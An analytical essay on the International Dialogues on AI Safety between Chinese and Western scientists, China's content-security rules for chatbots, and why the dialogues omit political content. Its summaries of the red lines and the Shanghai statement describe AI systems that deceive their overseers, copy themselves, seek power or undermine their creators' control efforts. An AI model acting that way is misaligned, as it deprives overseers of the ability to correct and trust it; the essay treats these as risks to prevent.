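# Why US–China scientific dialogues on AI safety keep to catastrophic risk and leave out political content

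## What are these dialogues, and what is content security?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists discuss how to keep artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. The scientists have met five times since October 2023 and issued a joint statement each time. They focus on catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of a whole society or more, such as mass casualties from a pathogen designed with AI, or an AI system that people can no longer stop. In China, AI safety also has a more everyday meaning. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to keep it from producing illegal or politically unacceptable material. Keeping such material out is called content security. Chinese uses the same word, *anquan* (安全), for content security and for preventing disasters, but the dialogues have dealt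 only with disasters.

### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 was a Track I event because the delegations spoke for their states. In Track II talks, experts speak for themselves. Some advise ministers, but none can commit a government to anything.

*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers of Track II meetings between American and Chinese AI experts to run them as joint inquiries rather than negotiations, keep confidential who said what, and consider publishing a summary afterwards. Its argument for a summary is that developers in either country have less reason to take burdensome precautions against a danger if they assume that developers in the other will ignore it. A public statement that experts in both countries take the danger seriously makes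 that assumption harder to maintain. Fynn Heide helped to set up IDAIS and now runs the organisation behind it, so the guide is a fair indication of how the IDAIS organisers were thinking at the start, although it covers such meetings in general.

Guest and colleagues also expected the Chinese participants to have closer ties to government, on average, than the Americans. They argued that the Chinese state has more political influence over universities and companies and is more directly involved in building advanced AI. They cited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a laboratory that develops large models with money from the central government and the city of Beijing. A few months later, BAAI co-hosted the second IDAIS meeting. Guest and colleagues still advised inviting Chinese experts, while keeping in mind that these ties might limit what the experts could say and affect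 how foreigners understood them.

The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* fit that expectation. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, signed three of the first four statements. Two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, signed the fourth. But the contrast is one of degree, because officials from elsewhere have also signed, including one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and one from Singapore's technology regulator.

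### How IDAIS works

Four scientists founded the series. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), they wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments, and prepare for cooperation to prevent the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

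FAR.AI, a research non-profit, organised that first meeting. Heide and a colleague, Conor McGurk, helped to develop it and then co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since. The Forum began as a project inside FAR.AI and is now an independent American non-profit. It describes its mission as global coordination to minimise "extreme AI risks".

| Meeting | Date | Partners |
|---|---|---|
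| Oxford (Ditchley Park) | October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024 | Berggruen Institute |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| London (Royal Society) | 17–19 April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative |

The meetings are small. Thirty-two people signed the Shanghai statement, most of them professors or researchers at non-profit institutes. The signatories also include an Anthropic researcher, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun and the head of RealAI, a Chinese AI security firm.

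A typical meeting moves from closed discussion to a signed statement, and then to a session with people in power. The Beijing meeting is the clearest example. On the first day the scientists compared research agendas, discussed possible regulation and agreed on red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should be allowed to have. On the second day they took the text to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI. FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but this is the organisers' own account and it names none of the officials.

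In Venice the scientists spent the first day discussing topics such as early-warning thresholds and ways to verify that a country is keeping its promises. Policymakers joined them on the second day, along with Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed the statement. In Shanghai the scientists again presented their text to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. The consultancy Concordia AI noted in *Special Edition* (2025), its review of that month's World AI Conference, that Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, held private talks with government officials around the same time. For London, Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes three days of drafting and signing but does not mention a briefing.

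The organisers publish the statement, the names of those who signed it and a short description of the programme. Anyone who did not attend has to rely on those texts to learn what the scientists chose to discuss.

### What Chinese rules require of a chatbot

Before chatbots, content security in China required websites and social media companies to police what users posted. The government extended this duty to generative AI in 2023, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August.

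The core of the regime is Article 4 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), quoted here from the English text in AGORA, a database of AI laws. It requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of national virtues, and to keep out material that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines national unity. The same clause covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Four further clauses deal with discrimination, intellectual property, the rights of other people, and accuracy. Article 4 therefore covers both matters that almost any government would regulate and criticism of the state that would be lawful in Europe or the United States.

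Other articles set out how Article 4 is enforced. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", as most public chatbots do, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. The government can block foreign services that break the rules. The measures don't apply to companies and universities that develop a model without offering it to the public.

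A technical standard turns these duties into tests. The Chinese authorities issued the current version, GB/T 45654-2025, in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters built on a technical document from February 2024, and a public draft followed in May 2024. Older commentary often refers to one of these earlier texts. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published an English translation of the final text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

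The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, which follow the five clauses of Article 4 in order:

- eight violations of core socialist values, beginning with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system
- nine forms of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as breach of copyright
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
- two failures of accuracy or reliability, which matter mainly in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance

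To test for these risks, a developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least monthly. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others at least 20. The developer also keeps a library of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspicious keywords, including at least 200 for each risk under core socialist values, and updates it weekly.

| What the assessor checks | Sample | Pass mark |
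|---|---|---|
| Answers to the main question bank | at least 1,000 questions | at least 90% of answers show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | at least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | at least 300, from a bank of 500 or more | at most 5% refused |
| Training data, read by people | at least 4,000 items for each type of data | at least 96% acceptable |

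The questions in the third row, which a model must not refuse, have to cover China's political system, its image, its history, its ethnic groups and its heroic martyrs. A developer therefore cannot pass by making the chatbot decline every question about China. The model has to answer many of them while avoiding the 31 risks. Keyword filters alone will not achieve that, so under the standard, developers are to treat the safety of output as a main measure of quality during training.

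The standard does not include its test questions. Alex Colville, writing in 2025 for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined a sample set that one of the main bodies behind the standard helped write. Those questions treat Taiwan's democratisation as a case of "undermining national unity" and advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Colville then tested some Chinese chatbots. Asked in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, the models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI named none and described the government's efforts to protect minority cultures. Alibaba's model named some programmes and praised the government's work. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process". Colville tried too few prompts to show how often this happens, but the answers are what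 one would expect from models that had to pass such a test.

The standard is officially voluntary. *TC260 National AI Standards*, a guide by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, lists it as "recommended", and the standard's drafters marked the appendices containing the risk list and test methods "for reference". But a company that wants to launch a public chatbot has to get through the filing process, which the standard is partly meant to support, according to its introduction. CSET's translators doubt how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

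By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services were on file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to its regular notice of newly filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications, which run on models already on file, had gone through a simpler registration. The notice still cites the 2023 measures as its legal basis. Enforcement continues after launch. The first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin on AI from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. Those totals cover all kinds of illegal material, so they do not show how much of it was political.

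### One word for both

English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks. *Anquan* covers both, so translators have to choose. The Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 has "Basic security requirements" in its own English title. CSET's translators preferred "safety" because they judged the text to be mostly about unforeseen problems and less about deliberate sabotage. Readers can't tell from either English word that the first items on the list are political. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of the draft of a companion standard on training data, says in its introduction that the term there covers people's physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

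The Chinese name of IDAIS, 人工智能安全国际对话, also contains *anquan*. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, uses the name in its report on the London meeting, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The standard has *anquan* in its title too, so a Chinese reader can't tell from the word alone that the report is about engineered pathogens and the standard is partly about Taiwan.

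Some institutions are involved in both the dialogues and content security. Tsinghua University, home to two of the four founders, helped draft the standard, as did RealAI, whose chief executive signed the Beijing and Shanghai statements. One of the standard's main drafters, Pan Xudong, shares a name with a Fudan University researcher who signed in Shanghai, and Fudan also helped draft it. Zhipu's chief executive signed in Beijing and its chief scientist in Venice.

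The methods overlap as well. The London signatories recommended that developers prevent biological misuse by filtering dangerous material out of training data, training models to refuse certain requests and monitoring use with automated classifiers. GB/T 45654-2025 also calls for filtering training data, testing models' refusals and monitoring what users type in, but for a different list of dangers. None of the 31 entries on that list mentions help with building weapons or the loss of human control over an AI system. Chinese officials address those dangers in other documents, notably the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025.

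In China, *anquan* refers both to content security and to the prevention of catastrophe, but only content security has a question bank, a pass mark and a regulator's filing number. At IDAIS, Chinese scientists and their Western colleagues discuss only catastrophic risk.

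## Which risks did the dialogues discuss, and what did they leave out?

All five IDAIS statements are about disasters, but the scientists' main concerns have changed. In 2023 they listed misinformation and damage to institutions alongside weapons and runaway AI. In 2024 and 2025 they focused mainly on AI systems that might escape human control. By 2026 they were writing mainly about criminals and terrorists who use AI to attack computer networks or engineer diseases. They never treated political content as a separate topic, and came closest to discussing it in their first statement.

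### Ditchley, 2023

More than twenty scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park from 18 to 20 October 2023, and some of them signed a joint statement, Tsinghua AIR reported. The text appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories first warned of misuse, writing that people could already get past developers' safety filters and that the most advanced systems were producing "compelling misinformation" and might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also warned that future systems might escape human control altogether. Even without malice or malfunction, they added, aligned systems, which do what people intend, could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions".

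Misinformation and the weakening of institutions are both at least partly political. But the signatories did not define misinformation or give examples of it, and none of the recommendations deals with it specifically. Article 4 of China's Interim Measures also bans false information, so a Chinese regulator and an American election official could both have agreed with the sentence while thinking of quite different material.

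The signatories did recommend that governments:

- register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies
- monitor large data centres and keep track of AI incidents
- require independent audits of the most advanced developers
- define red lines and shut down every copy of a system that crosses one

The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to satisfy regulators during training and again before release. Stuart Russell said that if developers cannot show that their systems are safe, "they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The signatories also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

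The signatories used the word "values" once, when they wrote that advanced systems must be aligned with their designer's intent and with "appropriate norms and values". They didn't say whose norms they meant or who decides what is appropriate.

### The five red lines, Beijing, March 2024

The scientists had called for red lines at Ditchley but had not specified any. In Beijing, they listed five in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

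| Red line | What no AI system should do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. Creating new systems of similar or greater ability counts too. |
| Power seeking | Take actions "to unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions |
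| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, autonomously, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines |

The Beijing agenda covers cyberattacks as well as weapons and loss of control, and most of its list concerns the conduct of the AI system itself. People often summarise it as weapons and loss of control, which obscures both points. Replication, power seeking and deception are things a system might do without anyone asking. Even the line on cyberattacks covers only those that a system can execute on its own, so a criminal who gets a chatbot to write part of an attack has not crossed it. Only the line on weapons is mainly about people whom AI helps, and it refers to "actors", which includes a government laboratory as well as a terrorist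 cell.

"Power seeking" and "deception" are defined narrowly, although the terms sound political. The deception line applies to a system that misleads the people responsible for it about its own dangers, not to a chatbot that lies to the public about an election or a massacre. The power-seeking line concerns the system's own power. It doesn't apply to a government that uses an obedient AI system to tighten its hold on a country, or to a company that uses one to dominate a market.

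The signatories described the Beijing list of red lines as non-exhaustive and promised to build on it at later meetings. They could have added a red line on political manipulation or mass surveillance without contradicting anything they had already signed. In Venice they cited the Beijing list and called for more scientific agreement about red lines, but added none. IDAIS's summary of the Shanghai statement mentions a call for red lines that can be verified worldwide, but no additions to the list. In London the scientists instead proposed capability thresholds for cyberattacks.

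To enforce the five lines, the Beijing signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. Each country would adopt rules that met a global standard, and its access to world markets would depend on the result of an international audit of those rules. Developers would have to use rigorous testing, numerical guarantees or mathematical proof to show that their systems would not cross the lines.

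China's filing system, by contrast, applies to services for the public. The scientists' Beijing proposal would require powerful models to be registered even if their developers never released them. It could therefore cover a powerful model that a laboratory kept for its own research, which could fall outside the Chinese rules, and leave out a small public chatbot that those rules cover.

### From rules to verification, Venice, September 2024

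Six months later the scientists discussed how governments could tell whether developers or other governments were following the rules. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) names two sources of catastrophe, loss of human control and malicious use, and deals mostly with mechanisms for preventing them.

They proposed that each country set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents. An international body would bring these authorities together to agree on model registration, incident reports, emergency plans and tripwires (danger signs that set off a response).

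Tests would become stricter as models became more capable. A model below an "early-warning threshold" would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above the threshold would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design was safe. Independent auditors would check the developer's claims. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks could shut a model down if someone ran it outside its intended scope.

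The signatories also wanted a set of international funds to pay for research on verification. The resulting methods would at first let a government check a developer's claims. Later, they might let governments check each other, using independent audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips.

The Venice text discusses geopolitics mainly as something to keep out of safety work. The signatories asked states to treat AI safety as "a cooperative area of academic and technical activity", separate from the wider competition over AI capabilities. They accepted that countries might need different safety frameworks and asked governments to make them comparable and recognise one another's. Although the signatories didn't say so, China could presumably keep its content rules and the United States could keep its protections for speech, as long as both applied the common rules on catastrophic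 risk.

In FAR.AI's report on the meeting, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin credited IDAIS with advancing "our understanding of extreme risks of frontier AI", which is a fair description of the Venice text.

### Deception, Shanghai, July 2025

In Shanghai the scientists concentrated on one of the five Beijing red lines. According to IDAIS, they discussed AI systems that deceive the people in charge of them and might then escape control. Their statement includes examples and case studies, and they concluded that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI noted in its *Special Edition* that earlier IDAIS statements had treated such risks as largely in the future. It found that much of the other content was similar to what the scientists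 had signed before.

They made three demands:

- developers should have to test their models for safety, with adversarial testing and with monitoring before and after release
- governments should agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards
- researchers should work on systems that are safe by design, so that nobody has to add safety afterwards

IDAIS described the overall aim as keeping advanced AI controllable and "aligned with human intentions and values". The reference to values returned two years after the first statement, from Ditchley, which had used the word "appropriate" instead of "human". Developers can't work out from either word what to do when people's values conflict.

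Within days of the meeting, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had helped to host the scientists, published a framework for managing severe AI risks that it had written with Concordia AI. Its list overlaps heavily with the Beijing red lines: cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, and deception. It also includes collusion, and persuasion and manipulation. The entry on persuasion and manipulation brings the framework slightly closer to politics, because it treats the manipulation of people as a possible severe risk, separate from an AI system's deception of its overseers. The Beijing list covers only the deception of overseers.

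### Non-state attackers, London, April 2026

The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR published in full, instead attributes the danger mainly to "non-state actors", whom the signatories defined as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The signatories judged that abilities that once required a state's resources were quickly coming within reach of these actors.

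The signatories put cyberattacks first because they thought these were the closest danger. They wrote that, on current trends, non-state attackers with minimal capacity would acquire some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that some damage was already likely because preparation had lagged. AI systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The signatories listed hospitals, water supplies, power grids, financial markets and air traffic control among the possible targets.

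The second topic was biology. According to the statement, leading AI systems had gone in two years from scoring well below PhD-level experts to beating them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving laboratory problems. Controlled studies had found that the systems gave people substantially more help with virology protocols than the internet alone. There was less evidence on physical laboratory work, though by mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with some of the steps.

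The remedies are more specific than those in the earlier statements. For cyberattacks, governments and developers would agree on capability levels that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. A "legal compact" would make this binding. The signatories thought delay especially important for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall them. Trusted defenders would get early access to repair flaws before attackers found them. For biology, the signatories wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and graded oversight modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use.

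They also said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. The Ditchley signatories referred only to "leading AI nations", and the Beijing and Venice texts name neither country.

The focus on non-state actors leaves out the two governments' own behaviour. For example, the signatories recommended nothing to restrain an American or Chinese intelligence agency from using AI to break into a foreign power grid. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks, by contrast, covered any system that could carry out a seriously harmful attack by itself, whoever owned it.

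Loss of control, which made up most of the Beijing list, comes up only in the last paragraph. There the signatories called events in cybersecurity a warning of the risks still ahead, including "loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems", but they offered no specific measures against it.

### What is missing from the statements

The table below records where seven politically sensitive subjects appear in the statements. The Shanghai column is based on IDAIS's summary.

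| Subject | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | – | – | – | – | – |
| Disinformation | "compelling misinformation" | – | – | – | – |
| Human rights | – | – | – | – | – |
| Privacy | – | – | in methods for checking safety claims | – | as a safeguard when developers monitor users |
| Surveillance as a danger | – | – | – | – | – |
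| Values | "appropriate norms and values" | – | – | "human intentions and values" | – |
| Military use by states | – | only in the line on weapons | – | – | – |

The statements leave out censorship. Chinese regulators treat politically harmful output as a safety risk, but the scientists did not call it one. They also did not warn that governments might use AI to silence people, a warning many Western critics of those regulators would give. The statements therefore neither adopt nor criticise the Chinese government's view of political content.

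Privacy appears only as a condition on proposed safety measures. The Venice signatories wanted "privacy-preserving" ways to verify safety claims, and the context suggests they mostly meant protecting the secrets of developers and states. In London, they asked developers to verify the identity of people who use the most dangerous models and to watch for misuse, with "appropriate safeguards for user privacy throughout". They also welcomed cooperation between developers and police forces, including Interpol. They didn't discuss how a government that regarded dissent as misuse might use such a system.

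The dialogues covered military use almost as little as censorship. The Beijing red line on weapons would apply to a state that used AI to design a nuclear bomb or a nerve agent, but no entry in the table concerns AI that picks targets, flies drones or advises commanders.

A signed text includes only what everyone was willing to sign, so some participants may have raised human rights or propaganda in the closed sessions but failed to win agreement, or decided not to seek it. None of the session topics that IDAIS published for Venice suggests a separate discussion of political content.

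### Do other channels keep to the same risks?

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have a longer-running Track II dialogue on AI and national security. In *From Geneva*, a podcast recorded during a United Nations conference, Hass and Edelman (2026) drew on seven years of Track II talks on that subject. The shared concerns they described were AI-enabled cyber and biological risks, which the IDAIS scientists had also chosen in London two months earlier. But national security is a wider subject than catastrophe. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has also produced a proposal on AI-generated political media, so political content has not been off limits in every unofficial conversation between the two countries.

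Other meetings have stayed close to the IDAIS agenda, often with some of the same people or institutions. During the July 2025 conference in Shanghai, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two Tsinghua centres and two Oxford groups held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. Participants came from several continents and met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. The workshop's title suggests it was concerned with emergencies, like the first of the Venice proposals.

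On 30 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill at which American and Chinese scholars spoke. The speakers included Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, both of whom had signed IDAIS statements. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) gives the event's title as "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation". The advertised subject was still human extinction, even though the meeting was public and an elected politician hosted it.

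The Singapore Consensus comes from a larger scientific exchange that Singapore organises, and it is less clearly about catastrophe. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) followed the second exchange, in May 2026. Its stated purpose was to encourage governments and companies to invest in safety research, so that the research keeps pace with AI's capabilities. The case for this investment rests partly on harm that has already happened, as safety incidents "now impact millions of users globally". Participants included people from Huawei, Fudan University and Zhejiang University, and a representative of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The Fudan participant, Pan Xudong, had signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai the year before. A research agenda can more easily include everyday harms because it can cover many kinds of failure without asking governments to forbid any of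 them.

A much broader agenda was available outside the US–China dialogues. On 27 March 2026, three weeks before the London meeting, The Elders, a group of former political leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, issued a declaration with AI experts and Nobel laureates. The signatories wrote that armed forces were putting commercial AI into weapons too early and that these systems had already led to breaches of international law. They warned that AI was helping to spread mass surveillance, discrimination and political misinformation and was eroding civil liberties, and they objected to the electricity and water that data centres consume. They also listed biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, but wanted governments to widen the meaning of AI safety to include AI's social, political and economic effects.

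## Was political content left out on purpose?

The agenda is narrow mostly because the founders were already worried about extreme risks. People close to IDAIS also advised concentrating on catastrophic risk and setting aside political disagreements between the two countries, but they did not name content security as a reason in any of the documents where they gave that advice. The common explanation, that the organisers wanted to avoid a quarrel about censorship, is therefore only partly right.

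### What the organisers' guide recommends

The best evidence of the organisers' thinking is the guide that Heide helped to write, though it gives general advice rather than the plan for IDAIS. Guest and colleagues published it on 31 October 2023, eleven days after the Ditchley meeting ended and the same day the Center for Human-Compatible AI announced the first IDAIS statement.

Guest and colleagues recommended a narrow scope because they thought it would help participants make progress. They noted that if a meeting covered every possible harm from AI, participants could discuss each one only superficially. They proposed concentrating on alignment failures, in which an advanced AI system pursues goals nobody intended. That left out misuse, including using AI to build weapons. They added that other risks also mattered and that other dialogues could deal with them.

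The scientists at Ditchley went beyond the scope the guide describes by discussing weapons and terrorism. That scope leaves out both bioterrorism and propaganda, so it does not separate physical dangers from political ones.

The guide comes closest to the common explanation in its advice on disagreements. Guest and colleagues suggested that facilitators ask participants to set aside broader disagreements about the roles of the United States and China and the relationship between them, and work where they could agree, for instance on technical questions about alignment. They called this "a difficult trade-off" because the broader questions are important too.

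They preferred technical subjects partly because technical problems more often have clear right answers and tend to be easier to settle than political disagreements. They also expected scientists who had worked together on technical problems to find later policy discussions easier.

They suggested not dwelling on military uses of AI, such as cyberattacks or detecting submarines, because people often treat national security as a contest in which one country's gain is the other's loss. Participants might then think about winning instead of preventing accidents. In London in 2026 the scientists did put cyberattacks first, but they wrote about attacks by criminals and other non-state groups, which both governments have reason to fear.

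Guest and colleagues also worried about the participants' reputations. Critics at home might accuse them of helping an adversary, and officials might think they were conducting foreign policy without permission. Facilitators could reduce these risks by keeping the discussion on AI and away from general relations between countries.

An argument about Chinese censorship would go against most of this advice, because it would be political and hard to settle and could get participants from either country into trouble at home. But Guest and colleagues did not draw that conclusion. They did not mention censorship, content control or human rights, and they mentioned values only in a footnote about open science. They noted that some AI safety terms have different nuances in English and Chinese and suggested that experts write a glossary, but they did not mention that the Chinese word for safety also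 covers the control of political content.

### Which topics are safe to discuss?

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) went into more detail about what to put on an agenda. It came out in May, two months after the Beijing meeting, and Heide was one of the people who gave comments on it.

They wanted topics that participants could discuss without helping a rival build more dangerous AI or revealing how capable their own country's systems were. Red lines, national regulation, the ways an AI catastrophe might happen, and methods for checking whether a model could evade human oversight all met these criteria. They were more wary of sharing methods for checking whether a model could help build a bioweapon, because testers often have to draw out a dangerous ability to measure it.

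Content security would pass this test easily, since China publishes its rules for chatbots. Guest and Williams recommended comparing the two countries' AI regulations, which they thought would be useful "even if the ideological objectives are very different". For example, the countries could compare views on whether to have one AI regulator or several.

Guest and Williams mentioned China's content rules only once, in a passage on misuse. They warned that Americans and Chinese would sometimes have "dramatically different views" of what misuse is. Few Americans, for example, would call it misuse to get a chatbot to produce something contrary to core socialist values. Before sharing a technique such as a filter for harmful requests, participants should therefore consider what else the other country might use it to block. Guest and Williams did not suggest keeping the content rules off the agenda.

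The passage shows that people around IDAIS knew of the difference, so ignorance doesn't explain the omission. Other researchers noticed it that year too. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a comparison of public statements from the two countries, reported that Chinese experts also discussed AI output that could "incite the subversion of state power".

### Looking for overlap

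A topic can also drop out without anyone deciding to exclude it. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects the two countries could discuss productively. Saad Siddiqui, who co-led the study, was at the Safe AI Forum. The team collected 44 government and company documents, 30 of them Chinese, and extracted 430 passages about risks from AI or ways of governing it. They graded the two countries' overlap on each subject as strong, moderate or weak, and analysed only the subjects where it was strong or moderate.

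A subject on which the two governments openly disagree would get a low grade under this method. Political content was not graded, because none of the eight risk categories on the team's final list is about it. The team adapted that list from the one used in AGORA and added a category for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons.

The researchers knew about the political content, though. They wrote that Chinese evaluations of AI models focus more on politically sensitive content and less on capabilities that matter for national security, and recommended that the two governments discuss those capabilities. They also cautioned that the subjects with the most common ground are not necessarily the most valuable to discuss.

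Siddiqui and colleagues began this work in April 2024, after the scientists had met twice, so it can't explain the original agenda. But it is a good example of how the search for common ground can leave out political content.

### What the Venice scientists wanted to carve out

In the IDAIS statement from Venice, the scientists asked states to "carve out" AI safety as an area for cooperation so that research on guaranteeing the safety of advanced AI could begin quickly. The request directly follows a passage on that research, and its purpose is more limited than keeping politics out. A government could keep safety research separate from the race for AI capabilities and still regard the control of political content as part of safety.

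Soon after the meeting, Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the institute that hosted it, argued in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that the scientists had a chance to influence events because they were disinterested and knew the technology first-hand. He didn't explain why they had left out political content, but a possible reason follows from his argument. Computer scientists have special authority on whether an AI system might escape control, but much less on what a state may forbid its citizens to read.

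### Which explanation fits best?

The founders' existing concerns best explain why the dialogues leave out political content. Stuart Russell had already written *Human Compatible*, a book about the problem of controlling AI. Bengio, Yao and Zhang co-wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which appeared six days after the Ditchley meeting ended. The Safe AI Forum still has the same priorities, according to *Safe AI Forum*, MATS's description of research placements there. Fear of human extinction would be reason enough to leave out propaganda, without any diplomatic motive. The founders would probably have chosen a similar agenda for a meeting with no Chinese participants.

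This does not explain everything, because the Ditchley signatories did mention misinformation and the weakening of institutions. Later statements mention neither subject. The scientists may have lost interest in them, run out of time or found them too difficult to agree on.

Lack of time is a reason to keep the list short, but it doesn't explain which subjects are on it. The participants' expertise explains the choice a little better. Guest and colleagues recommended inviting mainly people with a technical background, who would prefer to discuss how AI systems fail. But content security has a technical side too, and some of the Chinese participants had colleagues who had helped draft the chatbot standard.

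Limits on what Chinese participants could say are also a plausible explanation. A professor at a Chinese state university could hardly sign a text that criticised the Communist Party's content rules, and most Western scientists would not have signed one that endorsed them. The statements could therefore have left the subject out even if the scientists had discussed it at length. Guest and colleagues made a general prediction that Chinese participants would face such limits, but did not cite a case from an AI dialogue.

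The evidence indicates that the organisers deliberately concentrated on catastrophe, and that at least one of them advised participants to set aside political disagreements that might get in the way. There is much less evidence that they left out political content specifically to avoid a dispute about it. Content security does not appear as a reason in the guide, the paper on topics, the Venice statement or the Safe AI Forum's descriptions of its work. By contrast, Guest and colleagues explained in writing why they wanted to avoid military uses. An organiser may have explained the omission of political content in an interview or in private, and early drafts of the agendas might settle the question.

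### Agreement without shared principles

Whatever the organisers' motives, legal theory offers a defence of this way of working. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people in legal disputes often agree on an outcome and a modest explanation of it without agreeing on any fundamental principle. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein 1995) explains that they do this by moving to a more particular question when they can't agree on an abstract one. Sunstein's lecture *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* opens with a passage from John Stuart Mill making a similar point, that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary aims.

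For example, an American who cares most about individual liberty and a Chinese official who cares most about social order can both want to stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent, even if they disagree on why.

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguished agreement on abstract wording, such as "freedom of speech", from agreement on particular rules and practices. The IDAIS statements contain both. The red line against AI systems that copy themselves without approval is fairly particular. The phrase "appropriate norms and values" is abstract, and each signatory can interpret it differently.

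Stix and Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wrote about two groups of researchers, one worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and the other about more advanced future systems. They thought an incompletely theorized agreement made sense when the underlying disagreement looked intractable and a shared practical problem was urgent. The IDAIS scientists could reasonably say both conditions applied to them.

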